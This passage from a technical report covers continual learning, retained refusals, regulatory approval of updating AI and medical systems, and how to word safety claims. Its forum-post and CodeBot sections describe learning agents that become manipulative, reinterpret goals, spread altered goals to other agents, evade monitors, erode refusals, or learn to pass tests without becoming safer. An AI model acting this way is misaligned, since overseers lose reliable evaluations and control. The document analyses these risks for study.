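| L2P (separate learned prompts) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
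| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Training on all tasks together | – | 57.0 |

L2P had the best backward transfer and the worst final score, so it retained its earlier performance but learned little. LifeAlign did well on both measures, and its backward transfer was also positive when the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, but with a Mistral model its backward transfer on the judge's scores was −1.7.

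Li and colleagues report good experimental results but prove nothing about retention. Halving the conflicting part of an update still leaves half of it in place. The table also averages the harm-avoidance tasks with the others, and the judge's scores do not measure refusal rates.

### Goals that change after release

A model can also keep refusing standard test requests while its broader aims change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways this could happen to an agent that learns on the job.

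Learning after deployment could change an agent's goals in three ways. First, the developer no longer chooses the training data. An agent rewarded for sales might become more manipulative, much as people paid for billable hours can become less honest about their time. Second, an agent that reflects on its goals might reinterpret them. If helpfulness and honesty conflict, for example, it might decide that one always takes priority, and a system with lasting memory would carry that conclusion into later work. Third, agents that share memories or weight updates could pass altered goals to one another.

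The post also argues that safety training loses an advantage under continual learning. Developers can now make it one of the last changes before release, so no later training undoes it, but an agent that keeps learning will learn from the customer's tasks afterwards. Safety evaluations then become less informative. Removing dangerous knowledge from the original training data also helps less, because the agent can learn it later, perhaps from an attacker who supplies it one piece at a time. An agent that learns from a monitor's verdicts may also learn to evade the monitor.

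Most of this is a forecast, supported largely by analogies to people, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals. There is better evidence that rewards in live use can shape behaviour badly. For example, Cursor's coding model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. But this change in behaviour does not establish that the model acquired a new goal.

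The strongest reply is that developers can control which updates take effect. The post itself suggests withholding an update whenever a monitor rejects the output behind it, doing a small amount of character training before each redeployment, and releasing only snapshots that have passed thorough evaluations. Limiting how far a model can drift from its tested version would reduce the risk further, as would storing what it learns as readable text. The disadvantage of text is that an agent could copy its own files more easily than its weights.

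Learning can also repair faults. If an agent behaves badly in a new situation, its developer can retrain it quickly, which may work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. In the example with willingness $b$ and caution $d$, training on dangerous requests paired with refusals could raise $d$ from 5 to 8 while $b$ stays at 5, which would restore the original 5 percent compliance with dangerous requests. But the repair works only for the kinds of danger covered by the training examples, and the post concedes that a system good at learning new skills may not be equally good at learning better values.

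This reply is convincing if the developer tests the updated model as a whole. A monitor that only checks each training example separately could miss a loss of safety, because Qi and colleagues found that training on a dataset of harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

### Guarantees for a full-size language model

Freezing the base model's weights works for models of any size, so switching off an adapter restores the base model's refusals. This guarantee doesn't cover the model with the adapter switched on, which is the version that includes the new learning. Certified regions have been used for text classifiers built on frozen language models, but those classifiers don't generate text.

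Luo and colleagues prove a bound that does apply to a generative model of any size. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. For a given distribution of old prompts, let $H$ be the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and let $\bar D$ be the average KL per token between the old and the updated model, measured along answers that the old model writes. Then

$$|\text{change in refusal rate}| \le \sqrt{\frac{H\,\bar D}{2}}$$

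The bound requires no assumption about the architecture or the training method. It also holds for any other property that can be scored from 0 to 1, including properties that nobody thought to test. But it allows little divergence per token when answers are long. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a change of at most 5 percentage points requires an average divergence of at most 0.000005 per token. At 0.002 per token, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing.

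To bound the change in a model's refusal rate using KL divergence, a developer needs old prompts and both versions of the model, and has to estimate the average divergence from a sample. Because KL has no upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't directly give a margin of error for that estimate. The developer could instead use the same prompts to measure the refusal rate itself. Both approaches give averages over prompts like the old ones, so neither rules out a new phrasing that gets past the refusals.

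The bound also applies to one update at a time, after training has produced that update. None of these papers proves that a full-size generative model will keep refusing dangerous requests through future updates on data nobody has seen yet.

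## What regulators ask of systems that change after approval

Regulators have to decide about learning systems without such a proof. An approval normally covers a product as it was when assessed, and an update can make that assessment out of date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union each let manufacturers have some changes assessed in advance. European aviation regulators still expect a model to stop changing before it is used.

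### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan together with the device, the maker can make the changes in that plan without a new application.

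FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan have the same three parts that the December 2024 edition describes in detail. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often updates will occur and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

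The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. Test data must stay separate from development data and should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The evaluation also covers specifications that the change was not meant to affect, so it partly tests for forgetting. If a change fails the evaluation, the maker does not release it and records the failure. The maker may repeat the evaluation only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

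The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol controls those risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since updates that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, but if the original detected 95 percent of episodes and the margin were 2 percentage points, every later version would have to detect at least 93 percent. Comparing every version with the original also guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates.

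Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### Changes outside the plan and automatic updates

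A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and even an improvement can fall outside the plan. If the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker can extend software for assessing skin lesions to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a thermal camera.

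A planned change also loses its exemption if the maker departs from the protocol. In an FDA example, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct), so the maker needs a new application. Departing from a plan can generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can respond with measures that include seizing it.

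The guidance covers updates that software makes without human review, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider plans for these updates but notes their additional complexity, so makers cannot assume that it will accept them. It suggests that makers set limits on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. When the FDA issued the December 2024 edition, MedTech Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change in use.

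Few makers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. They checked each plan for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four in only 72 percent of the plans. Because the researchers worked from FDA databases, some missing elements may exist in documents that the makers have not published.

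### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*).

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the initial assessment must have covered the changes, so listing them is not enough. A change of software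 architecture that may affect compliance, or any change of intended purpose, still calls for a new assessment.

The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must determine a change. Nobody can list the weights that a learning system will have next year, but a provider can realistically describe which parts may change, what data they may learn from and what performance limits they must stay within. A broad description, such as "the model will improve with use", would give an assessor almost nothing to check. For many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that the description is precise enough.

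Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain. Suppose a system ranks 100 applicants from each of two universities, all equally able. It recommends interviewing 60 from the first and 40 from the second, and the employer interviews them and hires half of each group, which gives 30 hires from the first university and 20 from the second. If the system learns from hires per applicant, it will favour the first university even more, although both groups did equally well at interview. The provider could weaken the loop by training on hires per interview and by having the employer interview some applicants at random.

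A system can also forget without any feedback loop. Article 15 covers that case only through its general requirement that high-risk systems have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. As National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains, the postponement is not a general pause on AI regulation. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that these fixed dates replaced the Commission's proposal to link the start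 of the duties to readiness.

The EU's medical device rules also require an assessment. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the two sets of requirements apply to devices that keep learning. A maker that satisfies Article 43(4) should therefore also check whether the device rules require a new assessment.

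### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far written guidance for models that developers train and freeze before approval and left learning in operation for later. The main reason, according to its first AI roadmap (2020), was that software that keeps changing is much harder to assure, and EASA considered learning in operation incompatible with existing certification processes.

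In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA says it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions it was designed for. That evidence includes performance monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use and controlling every change to it. A model that adjusted its weights in flight would soon differ from the version the evidence covers. There would also be no pause to test the changes, as there was none for the X-15's adaptive controller. An airline's data can still improve a model if the developer retrains it on the ground and obtains any approval the new version needs.

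EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, build on an existing concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers collaboration between people and AI. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month comment period. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) lists supervised and unsupervised learning within the proposal's scope. Neither term specifies when a model learns, so including them does not amount to permission for learning in flight. EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

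The AI Act's exception for predetermined changes does not automatically apply to aircraft. The exception is in Article 43, which is outside Chapter III, Section 2, the part of the Act that EASA's terms of reference respond to. Section 2 does contain Article 15, on accuracy and feedback loops.

### What each approval covers

| Regulator or law | What the approval or assessment covers | Evidence | When a new one is needed |
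|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a plan | A device, a list of changes and the procedure for making and testing them | Test results for the device, and a protocol with acceptance criteria set in advance | For a significant change outside the plan, or one made without following the protocol |
| EU AI Act | A system and the changes its provider determined in advance | Technical documentation, tests and the measures for keeping the system in compliance | After a substantial modification |
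| EASA | A fixed model within a declared operational domain | Verification, validation and robustness tests, with configuration control | For a change that could appreciably affect airworthiness |

Neither the FDA, the AI Act nor EASA requires a mathematical guarantee against forgetting. The FDA's legal standard is a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which it expects makers to support with suitable studies and statistical tests. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. EASA comes closest to asking for a theorem. Its guidance calls for quantified bounds on how well a trained model will perform on new data, but those bounds apply to a single fixed model and don't cover what a later update could make it forget.

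A manufacturer may still offer a proof. A certified region of weights, for example, would give the FDA a precise boundary for automatic updates. The manufacturer would also have to show that the specification covers what matters to patients and that the test examples represent those patients.

### Planned changes and unplanned effects

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. A frozen model can become less accurate as patients, equipment or clinical practice change, and requiring a separate application for each update keeps the worse version in use longer. Dabek and colleagues argue that plans let makers improve devices quickly while specifying in advance how they will limit the risks, and call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity". Advance approval can also stop makers from relaxing their criteria after seeing test results. A maker that has committed to a sensitivity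 of at least 93 percent cannot later decide that 91 percent is enough.

A plan covers only what its authors foresaw. This is not a serious problem for deliberate changes, because a maker that wants to add an unplanned function knows that it has to apply again. Unplanned side effects are harder to deal with. Suppose 1 percent of the episodes that the intensive-care software should detect come from a rare heart rhythm. The original version detects 95 percent of these and 95 percent of all other episodes. A retrained version detects none of the rare episodes but does as well as before on the rest. Overall sensitivity falls from 95 percent to 94.05 percent, well within the 2-point margin, so a maker can follow the protocol for a planned update and still end up with a device that has forgotten how to recognise the condition.

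The FDA's recommendations reduce this risk. The agency suggests that makers identify high-risk subgroups for testing, monitor devices in use and consider criteria for restoring an earlier version. In this example, a separate minimum for the rare rhythm would have blocked the update. But someone has to think of the rhythm beforehand and collect enough cases to test the device on it.

Article 43(4) has a related weakness. If learning takes a system's performance outside the range the provider documented, the change was not predetermined and may require a new assessment. The provider can discover this only by measuring performance, and if the system updates itself automatically, people may already be relying on the new version. The objection is therefore strongest against untested automatic updates. When a maker tests a frozen version before release, the advantages of advance approval seem to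 outweigh the risk, provided the tests cover the old abilities as thoroughly as the new one.

### Liability for what a system learns

If a system causes harm because of something it learned after release, the manufacturer and the customer may disagree about whether the fault lies in the customer's data or in the manufacturer's decision to let the system learn from it. Supporters of manufacturer liability argue that the manufacturer chose the learning method and is best placed to test the result. Critics reply that such liability could discourage useful learning and that some customers control data the manufacturer never sees.

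The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive supports the first view. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared only after release, if the defect came from a software update within its control. Courts will probably have to settle how much control a manufacturer has over a model that learns from a customer's private data.

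## How to state the safety claim

Approvals, test reports and theorems each support a narrower claim than "the system is safe". A developer who keeps updating a model therefore has to say which versions and cases a safety claim covers, and for how long.

### Why a test result expires

A test measures one set of weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government institute today receives a model, tests it and writes a report before the developer deploys it. If the model then learns from its users, its weights change, and the report soon no longer describes the deployed model.

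The Initiative's post of January 2026 illustrates this with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, it learns from whatever satisfies its users. Many users who object to its refusals are security professionals with legitimate reasons, so CodeBot learns that complying usually pleases people. It refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it.

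The post suggests four responses and says none is fully developed. One is drift limits, which would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. Such a limit protects a property only if the distance bounds the change in that property. Distance between weights provides this bound inside a certified region, but elsewhere a small change in the weights can reverse an answer.

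Update logs would record what the model learned in use. They help investigators trace faults and developers find which data to remove before retraining, but they don't stop a bad update from reaching users. Separating stable parts from changing parts works if the developer can freeze everything a safety behaviour uses, which is hard in a language model because refusals share weights with other abilities.

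Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring that regulators can see. According to the post, a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from the tests, and may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data would avoid this.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that testing after every learning step would be ideal but is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. They propose letting copies of a system learn in a simulated environment before release and pausing the learning at intervals to test them. They would also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how deployed copies will change. They acknowledge that these tests can reveal a bad learning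 path but can't prove that none exists, however many good paths they find. They accept that thorough tests after each step are possible for systems with well-defined tasks.

### A claim, an argument and evidence

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are documented arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is an artefact such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

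The claim for a medical triage model that sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent might be that version 7 misses at most 2 percent of urgent cases. The evidence might be a report that it detected all 149 urgent cases in a test. The argument is that the cases were a random sample of the service's patients, and that a model with a miss rate of 2 percent or more would detect all 149 less than 5 percent of the time. If the cases came from a different kind of hospital, the report would still be accurate, but the argument would fail.

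A case study by Lee and colleagues shows how a claim can go further than a particular piece of evidence supports. In a pilot for government tenders, an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers, and the claim was that the new process was at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistency was 2.8 percent with the AI reviewer and 3.0 percent with two people, a difference of less than half a tender. Consistency also doesn't establish that the scores are correct, because two reviewers can agree on a wrong score. These figures support a claim of similar consistency on synthetic tenders, but the rest of the claim needs other evidence.

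### Safety cases that change with the system

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires the ministry's delivery teams to maintain safety cases throughout a product's life. This is laborious because the parts of a safety case depend on one another. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change makes many others necessary. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed dynamic safety cases to support safety management during operation.

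Later work connects claims to measurements. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires indicators that can reveal when a claim no longer holds. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure. For an aircraft that taxis by itself, one indicator is that it leaves the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations.

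Denney and Pai want such indicators to detect practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve service, no accident follows, and the system ends up running at a higher risk than the regulator approved. But an indicator within its threshold is weak evidence of safety. If the permitted rate is one departure per million operations, an aircraft with three times that rate would still have at most one departure in a million operations about 20 percent of the time.

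In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) update the confidence in a claim while the system runs. They give each claim a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. Their example is a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 before they allow for doubts about the data. In use, a monitor takes ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the nearby cones. Belief rises gradually while there are no violations and falls at once when there is one.

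This gives operators an early warning, but the rule deliberately departs from ordinary probability, so a belief of 0.95 is not a 95 percent confidence limit on the miss rate. The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied the right answers. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as evidence gets older. But once the weights are updated, the old counts come from a different detector, so increasing the uncertainty is not enough and the developer needs new evidence.

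Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for updates whose top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." The claim rests on a change-control procedure, indicators that stay within preset limits, an audit trail, and a comparison with the old version that shows no statistically significant decline. The comparison is the weakest part. If the old version misses 2 of 100 urgent cases and the new one misses 6, the measured miss rate has tripled, but the difference is not significant on a standard test. A fixed limit that every version must meet avoids this problem.

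A developer doesn't always have to redo the whole safety case after an update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that an update that leaves a component's interface unchanged may need only a local recheck. Methods for automating these decisions are still mostly proposals. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* reports few practical applications of dynamic safety cases, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds little direct evidence for automatic recertification of the continuously updated systems it reviews.

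### One version or the procedure that produces versions

A version claim is about one set of weights, as in "Version 7 misses at most 2 percent of urgent cases." A procedure claim is about how a developer trains, tests and releases versions, as in "With 95 percent confidence, no version we release this year misses more than 2 percent."

The best argument for version claims is that each patient's care involves a particular version of the model, and anyone with access to that version can test it. The test requires no assumption about the training algorithm, and an outside tester can repeat it. If a patient is harmed, investigators will want to know about the version used in that case.

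A safety claim about one version of a system expires at the next update, and a series of such claims gives less assurance than a single claim does. Suppose a developer tests twelve candidates on 149 urgent cases each and releases those that miss none. If every candidate has a miss rate of exactly 2 percent, the chance that at least one passes is about 45 percent, even though each claim of a miss rate below 2 percent has 95 percent confidence.

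Procedure claims can cover versions that don't exist yet, which is what the buyer, insurer or regulator of a learning system mostly needs. The FDA's predetermined change control plans rely on the same idea. Procedure claims also require the developer to count every test against a single error allowance.

A procedure claim permits some errors, and the version in use today may be one of them. The claim also fails if staff depart from the procedure. Its wording matters too, because some procedures control only an average. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* describes an approval method that can decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If the patient population changes only slowly, the method keeps the average loss below that fixed loss plus a margin. The average covers the whole period, so the loss in one month could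 be much higher.

A developer can make both kinds of claim. The procedure claim covers the year, and a record for each release identifies the weights, the date and the test result. This is harder if every customer has a separate learning copy. With 10,000 copies updated monthly, the developer would need to cover 120,000 versions a year, and each test would need 728 urgent cases without a failure. If the copies serve the same population, they can all use the same 728 cases each month, provided no copy has learned from them. Most of the work is then freezing and running every copy.

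### A triage model updated every month

Suppose the developer of the triage model, which gets a new version each month, writes, "It learns continually and retains 98 percent of its accuracy." If the model originally classified 95 percent of patients correctly, it now classifies 93.1 percent correctly, which means 190 more errors among 10,000 patients. If 500 of those patients are urgent and all the extra errors fall on them, the miss rate for urgent cases rises by 38 percentage points.

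The sentence also leaves out the starting point against which accuracy is compared. If the model retains 98 percent of its accuracy at each monthly update, it has 78 percent of its original accuracy after a year. The sentence doesn't specify the patients, the size of the test, the kinds of update it covers or the response to a failure either. A usable claim has eight parts.

| Part | What to specify | Triage model |
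|---|---|---|
| Property | What must remain true, and how people will judge it | The model marks urgent cases as urgent. Clinicians who have not seen its answer decide which cases were urgent |
| Operating conditions and data | The cases the system handles, and the source of the test cases | Adults who contact one regional service. Test cases are a random sample of the previous month's contacts |
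| Permitted updates | What may change, how often and from which data | One retraining a month on the service's records, with fixed weights between releases |
| Bound | The limit, and whether it applies to each version or to an average | Each released version misses at most 2 percent of urgent cases |
| Confidence | The chance of error, and how many tests share it | 95 percent for all twelve updates together |
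| Period | When the claim begins and ends | January to December 2027. Each test result lasts until the next scheduled release |
| Assumptions monitored | Conditions that could fail unnoticed | The mix of patients, the share of outcomes confirmed on time, and the match between tested and released weights |
| Action when one fails | Who does what, and how soon | Nurses take over triage the same day |

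The claim then reads: "With 95 percent confidence, none of the twelve monthly versions released in 2027 misses more than 2 percent of urgent cases among adults who contact the regional service. If a monitored assumption fails, the claim lapses and nurses take over triage the same day."

Dividing the 5 percent error allowance equally among twelve updates leaves about 0.42 percent for each. By the formula for failure-free trials, each update needs

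$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/12)}{\ln 0.98} = 271.3$$

or 272 independent urgent cases without a miss. Several calls from one patient about the same illness count as one case. If 5 percent of contacts are urgent, clinicians have to follow up about 5,440 contacts a month to find 272 urgent ones.

The 95 percent means that, over the whole year of testing, the chance of releasing any version with a miss rate above 2 percent is at most 5 percent. It does not mean that each released version has a 95 percent chance of being good. If every candidate were bad, the tests would reject nearly all of them, but any that got through would be bad.

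A model that marks every patient as urgent would satisfy the claim, so the developer should also limit false alarms, for example to 30 percent of non-urgent patients. If one confidence statement covers both limits, the developer has to divide the error allowance between them. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* has a similar rule for comparing versions, under which an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than a set margin on any other.

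### Missed cases, new patients and late labels

If the candidate misses even one of the 272 cases, the service doesn't release it, because one miss supports a limit no lower than 2.8 percent at the same confidence. Adding cases afterwards or retesting on the same ones would invalidate the result.

The strict rule, which allows no misses, will often reject good models. A model that misses 1 urgent case in 1,000 passes a test of 272 cases 76 percent of the time but has only a 4 percent chance of passing twelve monthly tests in a row. A developer who decides in advance to allow one miss needs 379 cases per update. The same model then passes each test 94 percent of the time and has about a 50 percent chance of passing all twelve.

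If an update is rejected, the previous version could stay in use, but it was last tested on an earlier group of patients. The developer may want to retest it on the current sample, or test a retrained candidate on fresh cases. Either extra test needs its own share of the error allowance. Planning for two tests a month, or 24 a year, raises the requirement to 306 cases per test.

A change in the population can make the claim false even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the service begins to accept children, who make up 10 percent of urgent cases. If the model misses 20 percent of the children's urgent cases and 0.5 percent of the adults', the overall miss rate is 2.45 percent. Because the claim covers only adults, nurses should triage the children until the developer has tested the model on them.

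Gradual shifts are harder to handle. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* assumes a limit on how much any candidate model's average loss can change from one period to the next. Suppose the same kind of limit holds for missed urgent cases and equals half a percentage point a month. A version tested on January's patients must then show a miss rate of at most 1.5 percent to stay within 2 percent in February. Demonstrating that rate takes 363 cases. The developer can check the assumption by running one frozen model on every month's cases. But with 300 urgent cases a month, chance can move a measured miss rate of 1 percent by about a point in either direction, so the check can detect only large shifts.

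Late labels make the test cases older. If clinicians need two more months to confirm which cases were urgent, the population may have shifted by 1.5 points between the test cases and the patients the version will handle. The test must then support a miss rate of 0.5 percent, which requires 1,094 cases. If confirmation took a third extra month, no number of cases would be enough, and the developer would have to update less often, shorten the follow-up or justify a smaller limit on the shift.

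Some cases never get a label. If a patient goes to another hospital after the model's advice to stay at home, the service may have no record of the miss. The random sample that clinicians follow up must therefore include contacts the model marked as non-urgent. Even with follow-up, the correct answer may be impossible to measure if the result changes what doctors and patients do. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* gives the example of a cancer blood test.

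### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence supports alone.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A randomised user test in which satisfaction rose | "On average, users in this test were more satisfied with version 7 than with version 6." |
| Backward transfer close to zero | "On these test sets, average accuracy on earlier tasks has hardly changed since the model learned them." |
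| 149 fresh urgent cases without a miss | "Version 7 misses at most 2 percent of urgent cases in this population, with 95 percent confidence." |
| A year of planned tests, with 272 fresh urgent cases and no miss for each release | "With 95 percent confidence, no version released this year misses more than 2 percent of urgent cases in this population." |
| A frozen part whose weights, statistics and settings all match the originals | "This part gives the same output as before for every input." |
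| Gradient projection or a penalty on weight changes | "We trained the model with a method that has reduced forgetting in experiments." |
| A theorem on expected forgetting | "If these assumptions hold, the average rise in loss over many training runs is at most this number." |
| A certified region checked on listed cases | "Every version whose weights stay in this region handles these cases correctly." |
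| A Lyapunov proof | "If the real system matches this model of it, these quantities stay below these limits." |
| A long-run coverage theorem | "Over this many rounds, the number of misses stays within this distance of the target." |
| A monitor that has raised no alarm | "The monitor has not detected a violation so far." |
| A verified fallback | "Whatever the learned part does, the system keeps this property as long as the sensor, the switch and the fallback work." |

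Combining a proof with a test can support a stronger claim. Suppose the developer certifies a region of weights, draws 149 fresh urgent cases, and proves that every version in the region detects all of them. With 95 percent confidence, every version in the region then misses at most 2 percent of urgent cases. This claim covers any number of updates within the region, as long as the population stays the same. Twelve separate tests would require 3,264 cases. So far, researchers have certified useful regions mainly for small networks and for classifiers on top of frozen networks.

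### Common misstatements

Developers often present an average as if it were a worst case. The claim "misses at most 2 percent of urgent cases" covers urgent cases overall, not each kind of urgent case. As with the rare heart rhythm in the intensive-care example, a model that misses every torn aorta but nothing else still meets the limit if those patients are 1 percent of urgent cases. It would pass a test of 272 urgent cases 6.5 percent of the time. To make the same claim about torn aortas alone, the developer would need 272 torn-aorta cases for each update.

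"The model is provably stable" can mislead readers into thinking that the model keeps its abilities. If the proof only shows that the weights stay within a range, the developer should write: "No weight can leave this range. We have tested separately whether the model still recognises urgent cases."

A model that stays safe on its old tasks may still be unsafe on new ones. Suppose an update teaches the triage model to recommend doses of painkillers, and a certificate shows that it still recognises the urgent cases it recognised before. The certificate doesn't cover the doses, so it doesn't support the claim that "the model remains safe after the update". An accurate claim would be "The update preserves the certified level of urgent-case detection. We make no claim about dose recommendations until we have tested them."

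A theorem also becomes misleading when a developer leaves out its conditions. "Forgetting provably shrinks as the number of updates grows" is true of certain linear models if one set of weights fits every task and the tasks arrive in random order. The triage model's monthly data don't arrive in random order because they follow the seasons, with influenza in winter and hay fever in spring. There is a corresponding upper bound on forgetting for tasks that repeat in a fixed cycle, but for a twelve-month cycle and a model with many more weights than examples, it becomes informative only after 20,736 monthly updates, or 1,728 years.
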